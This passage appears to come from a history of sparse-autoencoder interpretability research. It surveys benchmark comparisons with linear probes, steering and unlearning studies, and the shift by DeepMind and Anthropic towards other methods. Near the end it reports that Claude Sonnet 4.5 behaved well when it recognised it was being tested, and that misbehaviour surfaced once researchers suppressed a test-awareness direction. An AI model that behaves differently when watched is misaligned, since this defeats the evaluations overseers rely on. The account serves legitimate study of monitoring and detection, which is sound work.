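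Casper thought the experiments were brilliant but hand-picked. For the next paper, he wanted the team to decide in advance which behaviours to change, instead of choosing examples that suited its latents, and to compare the changes with those made by fine-tuning, ordinary steering and other established methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be awkward, since an SAE costs a great deal up front and very little for each use afterwards. He did not consider SAE research misguided, but he had begun to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability work was "safety washing", meaning research that makes a company look responsible without making its products safer. He argued that the publicity had consequences, citing a policy memo claiming that researchers had already solved the problem of understanding AI models.

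Readers replied that Casper was blaming the wrong people. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made the claim to the UK parliament and in a letter to President Biden, while Anthropic's researchers had said repeatedly that the problem was far from solved. One reader thought the firm had lied, and the programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, later admitted that the claim was false. Casper agreed that the criticism was basically fair, but he still thought that sentences like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" encouraged the misunderstanding, and that researchers should write with hostile or careless readers in mind.

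The reply is convincing as a defence of the paper, which has a long section on limitations and says that the team had no way of knowing whether its loss measured the right thing. It is less convincing as a defence of the Golden Gate demonstration, because Anthropic's short announcement mentioned none of those limitations and far more people must have chatted with the model than read the paper.

Another reader defended the lack of baselines by arguing that independent researchers could compare SAEs with other methods, but only a company could find out whether SAEs worked on a model of that size. This is a good argument for doing the scaling experiment first. However, Anthropic already had everything it needed to run the comparisons on Claude 3 Sonnet, while outsiders, who had no access to the model's activations or the SAEs, could run them only on other models.

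A more technical comment raised a problem with using latents as alarms. The commenter had looked through examples for a latent about dangerous AI and found text plainly on the topic among its weakest activations. If so, an alarm that ignored weak activations would miss real cases, and one that went off at any activation would presumably raise many false alarms. The commenter had picked the example by hand, as Anthropic had picked its own, but Templeton and colleagues had also said they had difficulty measuring how often a latent misses its concept.

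On 5 August 2024 Christopher Potts of Stanford wrote on Twitter that the field's rapid convergence on SAEs seemed premature, because no record of empirical successes justified concentrating on them and excluding other options. In 2026 he said that from about 23 May 2024, the day of the Golden Gate demonstration, to 26 March 2025, people would say "mech interp" and mean only SAEs, and that he often met junior researchers who thought no other approach was conceivable. In his view the mathematical argument for SAEs was too shaky to make up for the lack of results, and a rational field would have divided its effort among several approaches.

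Potts is well informed but not neutral. He works on a rival family of methods, which test hypotheses about a network by swapping parts of its activations, and he coauthored a benchmark on which SAEs did badly. He was also writing after the reputation of SAEs had fallen, and could easily have remembered the earlier enthusiasm as universal. His starting date looks too late, since ARENA had SAE exercises by December 2023 and DeepMind's team was working mainly on SAEs before the demonstration. The junior researchers he describes are still some of the best evidence of imitation from this period, because they apparently could not name the alternatives to SAEs, as someone who had compared several methods could. His objection of August 2024 doesn't depend on hindsight. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had published their largest SAEs without comparing them with a linear probe trained on a reasonable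 amount of data.

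## Tests against simple baselines, late 2024 to spring 2025

Between October 2024 and March 2025, several groups ran the missing comparisons, testing SAEs against simpler methods for detecting concepts, steering models and removing dangerous knowledge. The simpler methods usually performed better.

Until then there had been little evidence on whether SAEs helped with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two papers reporting that they had failed to help, and cited three successes, each a case study. In one of these, SAEs beat the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when labelled data was scarce.

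### Why probes should win, and why SAEs still had a chance

A linear probe takes the activation itself as input, while a probe built on an SAE takes latents computed from the activation. These latents cannot contain more information than the activation does, and an SAE always discards some.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first reflects the topic of a request, and the second, which is much fainter, reflects whether the person means harm. A harmful request gives (1, 0.05) and a harmless one gives (1, −0.05). An SAE that ignores any reading weaker than 0.1 reconstructs both as (1, 0). It has reproduced more than 99 per cent of each activation's squared length, but the two requests now look identical. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) reads 0.05 and −0.05 from the original activations and gets both right. (A probe on latents does have one extra freedom, because the ReLU lets it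 draw boundaries that are not flat, but it can't recover what the encoder dropped.)

The case for SAEs rested on what happens with new data. Smith and colleagues distinguish three things that a probe can learn from its training examples:

- Noise consists of accidents in those particular examples. It disappears even in fresh examples from the same source.
- Spurious correlations hold throughout the source but not elsewhere. If all the harmful requests in a dataset happen to be commands, for instance, a probe may learn to detect commands.
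- The true signal holds everywhere.

An ordinary "dense" probe has thousands of weights, so it can base its answer on many faint, misleading clues. Some come from noise, which more training data reduces, but others are spurious correlations, which more data doesn't remove. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE latents. If those latents represented real concepts such as violence or danger, the probe should select the relevant ones and keep working on unfamiliar data. Researchers therefore expected SAE probes to do slightly worse than dense probes under ordinary conditions, but better when training examples were few or the data changed.

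### A test on 113 datasets

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels led the broadest test of this prediction, as a MATS project under Nanda. The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They built each SAE probe in three steps:

1. They ran Gemma 2 9B on a text, took the activation at the last token in layer 20 and passed it through the encoder of a Gemma Scope SAE.
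2. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.
3. They fitted a linear classifier to those latents alone.

They then tested how much SAE probes would help a practitioner who already had five ways of classifying raw activations, including an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network. For each task, the practitioner would pick the method that did best on validation data and apply it to fresh test data. The team repeated this with SAE probes among the options and looked for any rise in the test score. Choosing the method on validation data guards against luck, because a researcher who tried many SAEs and reported the one with the best *test* score would often find an apparent winner by chance.

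Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The team had half expected that, since a dense probe needs little help when data is plentiful. They also made the tasks harder in four ways:

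- **Scarce data:** they cut the number of training examples, in the extreme case to two.
- **Class imbalance:** they varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent.
- **Label noise:** they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Changed distribution:** they trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered versions, for instance in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

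Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance, even though the practitioner chose them for up to 40 tasks. Validation scores are a poor guide to test scores when labels are noisy or the data changes, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with a linear probe. The SAE probe was no better with noisy labels and often worse on changed data, where sparsity was expected to give it the clearest advantage.

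One of the failures was on a task to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but it scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent had responded in several languages, but it was a famous example from a much larger model, and it was little evidence of how a typical latent would behave.

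The team used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have given the baselines a slight advantage. A dense probe can combine weak signals of a concept, but a sparse SAE probe may need a layer where the model represents the concept cleanly, and that layer could differ from task to task.

### How an early gain disappeared

In October 2024 a team at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken reported a slight advantage for SAE probes at detecting misuse of biology. These probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent.

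But the SAE probe now used every token in the prompt, while the baseline still used only one. Anthropic had also extended its baseline to the whole prompt, by taking the highest value of each entry of the activation across tokens, but this works poorly because a single entry usually has no meaning by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. SAE probes beat this stronger baseline on 8.7 per cent of datasets. Most of the apparent gain had come from using more of the text, which a probe can do without an SAE.

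SAEs looked better as a way to find mistakes in data. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its output often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the results differed from a quarter of the labels. A linear probe trained on the same faulty labels also revealed the problem, so finding it did not require an SAE. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the single latent was considerably more accurate than the probe, because it had been learnt without labels and the labellers' mistakes had not affected it.

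In another dataset, meant to separate human from machine writing, a latent for punctuation scored 0.82. The machine-written texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The team later found the same flaw by running a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and checking where it responded most strongly. The SAE was more convenient because Neuronpedia already had software for inspecting latents. An SAE can also show several clues at once, whereas a single probe blends them into one direction.

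The study also tested whether newer SAE designs were more useful, comparing eight published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs did slightly better under ordinary conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant and was smaller than the differences between neighbouring designs. Researchers had steadily improved reconstruction, but this had brought little or no improvement on this task.

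Kantamneni and colleagues did not judge SAEs as a whole by their study, because probing is only a proxy for usefulness and even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. Another group had combined several changes to SAE probes and beaten ordinary probes on safety-related datasets, but the ordinary probes in that comparison each read only one token.

### Detecting harmful requests

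Smith and colleagues at DeepMind studied one task in more depth. They wanted to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful, which a company might want to monitor. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. For the out-of-distribution test, which uses data unlike the training data, they used 3,850 prompts from different collections.

The team made the task difficult by disguising some of the prompts. Some harmful requests came with text meant to get past the model's safety training, and some harmless ones contained alarming words. The disguises in the test prompts did not appear in the probes' training data. A harmful request still counted as harmful if its disguise worked and the model did not refuse, so a probe could not succeed just by predicting refusals.

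The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and at least 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No probe using a single latent could fit even the training set. Probes using five or more latents came close, and those using about 20 fit the training prompts and handled new prompts of the same kind. On the unfamiliar prompts, though, these sparse probes did distinctly worse than the dense probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

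DeepMind had trained the original SAEs on ordinary text rather than real chatbot conversations, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and training new SAEs on conversations from scratch gave similar results. Unsuitable training data therefore explained only part of the failure.

To measure how much information the SAEs had discarded, the team trained dense probes on the reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, this lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With fine-tuned SAEs, the score fell by 0.0024 and 0.039. A reconstruction can therefore seem almost perfect for a task on familiar data but do worse on unfamiliar data. Because the probes were dense, the losses came from the SAE and not from limiting the probe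 to a few latents.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the sparse probes generalised badly. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have helped. The SAEs may also have missed the necessary concepts or learnt them badly. More awkwardly, latents may represent spurious patterns just as cleanly as meaningful ones, so that making a probe sparse would not steer it towards the meaningful ones. If so, the original argument for sparsity was wrong, and would still be wrong with better SAEs.

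The SAEs did help improve the experiment. Among the latents that best separated the two classes, the team noticed one that responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which also gave the linear probe cleaner training data. They thought this had slightly favoured the probe, though they suspected that a simpler method would have found the problems eventually. Another group, Apollo Research, had meanwhile found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

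### Is it fair to test SAEs on a known concept?

A reader of the DeepMind post objected that the test's design favoured the probe. The researchers had chosen a human concept, collected clean examples of it and asked which method matched the labels better, which is what a linear probe is trained to do. An SAE is meant to find the concepts that the model itself uses, and these may differ from ours.

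The reader called the model's version of harmful intent "schmarmful" intent. It might almost always match the human labels but differ in unusual cases. An SAE that had correctly found this concept would do worse than a probe trained on the human one, even though the model's version might better predict what the model will do. The reader suggested predicting the model's future behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a request.

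Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made the related objection that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let people choose which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those latents.

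In a small test, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the out-of-distribution score on two of the three tasks they tried, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than what the probes had lost when the data changed, and the "living room" latent failed in French even though it was entirely relevant, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

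Nanda agreed that SAEs remained promising for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. But he said many researchers had originally hoped for a complete and crisp set of the model's concepts, which should have done better on this task. He also argued that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied with a close second place, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAE was poor. He added that this experiment was only one of several reasons he changed his mind.

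Nanda's answer is strong on the practical question, since someone who has labelled examples and wants a detector should train a probe, whatever concepts the model uses. It is weaker as evidence about whether SAEs find the model's own concepts, because an SAE that did find them could still have performed worse than a probe. The objection also weakens the case for SAEs, because a method that accurately finds concepts slightly different from the ones people need is much less useful for safety monitoring than its supporters had hoped.

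### Steering and the AxBench benchmark

The Golden Gate demonstration showed steering but did not compare it with a simple prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from a Stanford team that included Christopher Potts, made that comparison. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each should have had a matching latent.

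For the methods that learn from examples, a language model wrote texts that contained each concept, and the team paired these with ordinary texts from the Gemma model. This gave 144 training examples per concept, at a total cost of less than a cent. For steering, a second language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low rating reduces it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A fluent answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction would get ratings of 2, 2 and 0, for a final score of 0.

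The table gives average scores across the four layers. Detection is an AUROC, and steering is on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
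| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

By this measure, asking the model to mention a concept worked more than five times as well as steering with an SAE latent. But the linear probe steered even worse than the SAE. A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it does not necessarily make a model write about the concept, so a good detector can steer poorly. ReFT-r1, which the Stanford team introduced in the same paper, also uses a single direction for each concept but scored much better. This suggests that the problem was the directions SAEs supplied, not steering with a single direction.

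When Wu and colleagues chose a latent using labelled examples instead of relying on its description, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Good latents often existed, but the automated descriptions led the team to choose the wrong ones. They acknowledged that SAEs had done badly at least partly because of these descriptions, which tended to focus on individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Even so, 0.917 was hardly better than the score from counting words, which requires no access to the model's activations. Choosing latents with labelled examples also did not improve steering.

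More than a year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, responded to the steering result by replacing the latents' descriptions with topic tags. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which the latent was active, and tested how well that share predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags, as well as latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each.

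On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, roughly 0.6 on the larger model. Dropping the filter based on how latents affected the output made only a modest difference. Since the remaining steps used only data on when a latent was active, this means a latent that tracked a topic in people's posts usually made the model write about that topic too, as one would hope if it represents something the model uses.

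The comparison with LoRA is less reliable. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which measured it on a different set of concepts, and they had selected their own concepts because a latent matched them well. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because they were simpler, so LoRA might have too. Prompting still beat the SAEs. The new method also needs labelled data, so it loses much of the advantage of learning without labels. The paper shows that AxBench underestimated what SAE latents could do, but not that people should use them to steer models. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

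### Removing dangerous knowledge

If a latent represented dangerous knowledge, switching it off might remove that knowledge from the model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, also a MATS project. They used 1,273 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge of hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for one of their two small Gemma models.

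Setting a relevant latent to zero had no noticeable effect, so the researchers had to force it to a negative value whenever it became active. In one example, they tested a latent for evolution and adaptation on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the latent at zero, the model still gave the right answer with more than 99 per cent confidence. At about −20, it gave a wrong answer with equal confidence, whereas a model that had forgotten the answer might be expected to be unsure.

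Farrell and colleagues compared the SAE method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text. Both methods could remove a similar number of the model's correct answers. The SAE method did more harm to the model's answers in unrelated subjects such as history and geography, although it seemed to do less harm to the model's predictions on ordinary web text. They concluded that the SAE method's side effects were similar to RMU's or larger, and that SAEs or the way people edited them would have to improve a lot.

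They also checked whether the latents' directions mattered. They kept the original latents as detectors but, whenever one activated, pushed the model along a randomly chosen latent's direction instead. In one model this made unlearning much less effective, so the specific directions mattered. In the other, random directions worked just as well, which suggests that the SAE had only detected the topic and that any sufficiently large push would then disrupt the answer.

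RMU was also an imperfect standard. After RMU, one model chose option A on 62 per cent of the questions, so it may have partly lost its ability to answer multiple-choice questions on the topic. Five months later, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) gave a more optimistic view of the SAE approach.

The negative results were not fully independent. Farrell and colleagues, the Stanford team, Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team all used Gemma Scope SAEs, so a flaw peculiar to those SAEs could have affected all four studies. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments with different SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, and Farrell and colleagues trained some of their own. Arthur Conmy worked on both the unlearning study and the DeepMind study. The Stanford team was the most independent of the four, but it too thanked Nanda for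 advice on how to select latents. These ties at least make it less likely that the SAEs did poorly because the people testing them lacked experience.

### Do the latents belong to the network?

Two results from January 2025 made it harder to take for granted that a latent can reveal something true about the model even when it is useless for a task.

The first test came from the team that had trained SAEs on networks with random weights. In a revised and retitled version of their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) blame the scoring. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents, then looked at texts with some tokens highlighted and judged from each description whether the latent really responded to those tokens.

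In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the team fed the trained network fresh random numbers in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance. The test could therefore detect meaningless latents, but it could not distinguish what a network had learnt from structure already present in the text. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which may be why Bricken and colleagues saw a clear difference in their one-layer network in 2023.

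Superposition may explain how a random network could produce readable latents. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE could still recover it. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in small experiments these seemed to preserve or strengthen the sparse structure.

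Heap and colleagues found a difference between SAEs trained on random networks and those trained on trained networks that the automated scores missed. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In random networks, most latents responded to one token or a few. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The paper therefore did not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* added further random baselines.

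Smith and colleagues described another way these scores can mislead. Most latents in an SAE could each detect one particular pair of words, while a small group of uninterpretable latents did nearly all the reconstruction. The average latent would then be easy to describe, but the latents active on a typical text would not be. The researchers recommended giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

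The second result was that SAEs trained in the same way can learn different features. Leask and colleagues had reported a 94 per cent match between two small SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30 per cent of the latents appeared in both. They found the same problem in three language models and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs, which had done well on the plot of reconstruction against sparsity, were less consistent than the older ReLU version. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's latents are one useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

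Later work made the disagreement between training runs look less arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another training run. The stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction and predictive performance. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

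However, the unstable latents could still reflect real structure in the network. Suppose part of the network's activity is spread over a plane with no preferred directions. One SAE might cover the plane with latents pointing right, left, up and down, and another might use the four diagonals. None of the latents would match, but both SAEs would have found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues showed in artificial data that SAEs can recover the same space even when none of their latents in it match. The 30 per cent figure is therefore less worrying for someone who wants a rough picture of what a model represents than for someone who hopes to find one rare, dangerous concept.

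## DeepMind's announcement and the partial retreat of 2025

On 26 March 2025 the DeepMind team published its results on harmful requests in a forum post, along with other findings it did not consider suitable for a paper. Most of the post described experiments, but its influence came largely from a decision the team announced at the top.

### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. They would keep using SAEs as a tool for studying models, and they left open the possibility of returning to fundamental research. They did not think SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them, but they speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them.

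Smith and colleagues at DeepMind called their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Around the same time, Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar problems with probing, Farrell and colleagues with unlearning, and Wu and colleagues with steering. The DeepMind team still thought no single failure meant much, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best, but they were worried by how few successes there were. Most of the clear wins involved simple concepts or contrived settings. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat simpler tools. This inference is sensible, but it depends on how hard people had looked for such tasks, and most of that search had taken place in the previous six months. The team also admitted that it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental fault from a fixable one.

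The DeepMind team advised researchers who kept working on SAEs to spend much less time improving the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity, and more time finding out why SAEs fail at downstream tasks. It considered Matryoshka SAEs a good example, because their inventors had picked a known fault and reduced it. The team also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with much less compute, because someone who no longer expects to find a model's true concepts can accept a less precise tool. The team itself chose to work on three other topics: comparing models before and after a change in training, studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer.

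Smith and colleagues tested only SAEs, but they also doubted that related methods, such as transcoders, would transform the field any time soon, if ever.

### How others retold it

An editor of the forum singled out the post for praise, partly because the team seemed to have changed its mind by about the right amount. Later accounts were less accurate. Seven weeks after the announcement, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) opened *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* by claiming that DeepMind was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability. This was wrong, since the three topics the team had chosen were all about interpreting models. Later in the essay, they made the narrower claim that DeepMind had deprioritised SAEs.

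The broad version suited their argument better. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not try to predict by tracing every molecule. They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They describe SAEs as the latest in a series of disappointments that includes saliency maps. They prefer representation engineering, an approach Dan Hendrycks helped develop, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. They may be right, but a team's move from one kind of interpretability to another is weak evidence for their argument.

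Arthur Conmy, a member of the DeepMind team, wrote in an exchange on X that he had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general and had mostly moved to other work. Samuel Marks, who defended SAEs, argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier is not an interpretability method, because nobody tries to understand the direction it finds. In his view, when such a probe beats an SAE, researchers should conclude that they need interpretability as a whole, and not only SAEs, less than they thought.

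Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who thinks the field has been too quick to give up on SAEs, simplified the announcement in another way. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, he writes that the DeepMind team was stopping work on SAEs and starting on probes instead. The team had recommended probes as low-compute monitors for unsafe behaviour, but did not list them among its new research topics.

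### Anthropic moves to transcoders

By 27 March, a day after DeepMind's post, Anthropic had published two papers that relied on transcoders. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison (2025) introduced the papers as a follow-up to the research behind Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic must have started the work long before DeepMind's announcement, so the papers cannot have been a reaction to it.

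A transcoder has the same two parts as an SAE but a different target. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons, called an MLP, that reads the residual stream and adds something to it. An SAE takes an activation and tries to rebuild that same activation. A transcoder takes what goes into the MLP and tries to predict what comes out. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write it as follows, in the notation used for SAEs above:

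h = f(W_E x + b_E)

y' = W_D h + b_D

Training reduces the squared error ‖MLP(x) − y'‖² while again keeping most of h at zero. Each latent therefore represents a small part of what the MLP does, rather than part of what the residual stream contains.

Transcoders make it much easier to trace how one latent affects another. With SAEs, the MLP's own neurons lie between latents in different layers, and their response to one latent depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder replaces those neurons. Suppose a latent in an early layer is active at strength 2 and writes in the direction (1, 0), and a latent in a later layer reads the residual stream with weights (0.5, 0.3). The first latent then contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the input of the second. This calculation holds as long as researchers keep the model's attention, which moves information between words, fixed at the values it had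 on the text being studied. They can then add up such contributions and graph the steps that led to an answer.

Anthropic used a more elaborate version, the cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. It is meant for features that a model spreads over several layers, which separate transcoders would list repeatedly. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and drew graphs for individual prompts. The second paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

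The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so the graphs also need "error nodes", which hold whatever the latents missed. Garriga-Alonso credits this trick to earlier work by Marks on circuits made of SAE latents. The errors do not matter much for a given prompt if the explanation runs mostly through latents, and when it runs through an error node, researchers at least know that they have missed something.

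Transcoders can also make the opposite mistake and produce a tidy graph of steps the model never took. Suppose a model computes B from A in one layer, and C from B in a later one. A cross-layer transcoder can let the latent for A write C directly, which gives the right output with one fewer active latent. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week project, found this shortcut in a toy model whose true workings were known, and showed that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but there too, transcoders with and without cross-layer connections sometimes produced sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. The shortcut closely resembles absorption, in which an SAE activates fewer latents by folding one feature into another's latent.

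Anthropic therefore still held the assumption behind SAEs, that a long list of latents, few of them active at once, would give a readable account of a model. On the day the papers came out, Conmy called the work exciting but told Marks that even with this progress, SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment in them.

### Lee Sharkey's group turns to weights

Lee Sharkey's group went further and gave up on SAEs, although Sharkey had supervised one of the two 2023 papers that started the boom. The group began to decompose a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. According to Garriga-Alonso, it did so for theoretical reasons to do with how transformers represent concepts.

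The idea is to split the weights into simple pieces that add up to the original, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. For example, a layer that doubles its first input and triples its second can be split into a doubling piece and a tripling piece. On the input (1, 0), the doubling piece alone gives the correct output, (2, 0), so the layer does not need the tripling piece. On (0, 1), it needs only the tripling piece. In a real network nobody knows the pieces in advance, so an algorithm has to search for them.

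Weight decomposition avoids one weakness of SAEs. Heap and colleagues had found that SAEs gave similar scores on trained and random networks, probably because much of the structure in activations comes from the text. Training produces a network's weights, so researchers who decompose them are less likely to mistake the structure of the text for something the network has learnt. They still have to show that the method finds the right components and that it can do so in a large model.

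Sharkey's group probably began moving away from SAEs before DeepMind did. The forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* discusses the random-network result, which appeared in January 2025, as recent news. One answer mentions a group that had already diversified away from SAEs with a weight-based approach, a description that fits Sharkey's group.

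### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

DeepMind announced a much bigger change on 1 December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how its interpretability team had spent the past year moving away from its old aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now wanted to solve problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, using whatever methods worked, and it said explicitly that this was broader than mechanistic interpretability. The claim Hendrycks and Hiscott had made in May was now much closer to the truth.

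Under the new approach, a researcher starts with a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests, and then finds a task on an existing model that gives measurable feedback. The team calls this a "proxy task", but it is close to a downstream task and has little in common with proxy metrics such as reconstruction error. The researcher tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and turns to complicated methods only when these fail. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that would show whether they have learnt anything.

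The team used SAEs as its main example of how not to do research. It had spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to make any activation readable, but felt that it had learnt little in the six months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper about whether this was possible. Researchers had shown that SAEs still worked on large models, and new designs had reduced the reconstruction error. But nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what a smaller one would let people do. The team blamed its own "significant tactical errors" and thought that it would have made much faster progress by testing SAEs on tasks from the start. It had also come to think that SAEs could turn up things nobody had thought to look for, but that a researcher who already had a question would do better to build a dataset for it.

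DeepMind's main example was Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. By DeepMind's account, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore looked for a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. They derived it from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it while the model ran, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8 per cent of cases.

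SAEs did not beat this simple method, although researchers had spent years working on them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions. The DeepMind team added that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. Because the team knew the method well, its failed prediction is good evidence against SAEs, but the test covered only one concept in one model, and the team had picked the example because it was unusually clear. DeepMind also raised a possible flaw in the audit. If the direction contained some misalignment as well as test awareness, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, though the team did not think this had happened.

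The broader argument met more resistance than the verdict on SAEs. One commenter objected that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that nearly all progress comes in small steps. The interpretability researcher David Bau wrote a response called *In Defense of Curiosity*. Christopher Potts, who in 2024 had called the field's convergence on SAEs premature, pointed out that the team had given reverse-engineering only about four years, when one might expect it to take 40 or even 400.

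DeepMind's team was divided over how much curiosity-driven research there should be. It agreed that some people should keep doing such research but thought the field already had too much of it because researchers enjoy it. The team was urging others to change direction, but it admitted that it found it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering was overcrowded.

### The people who stayed

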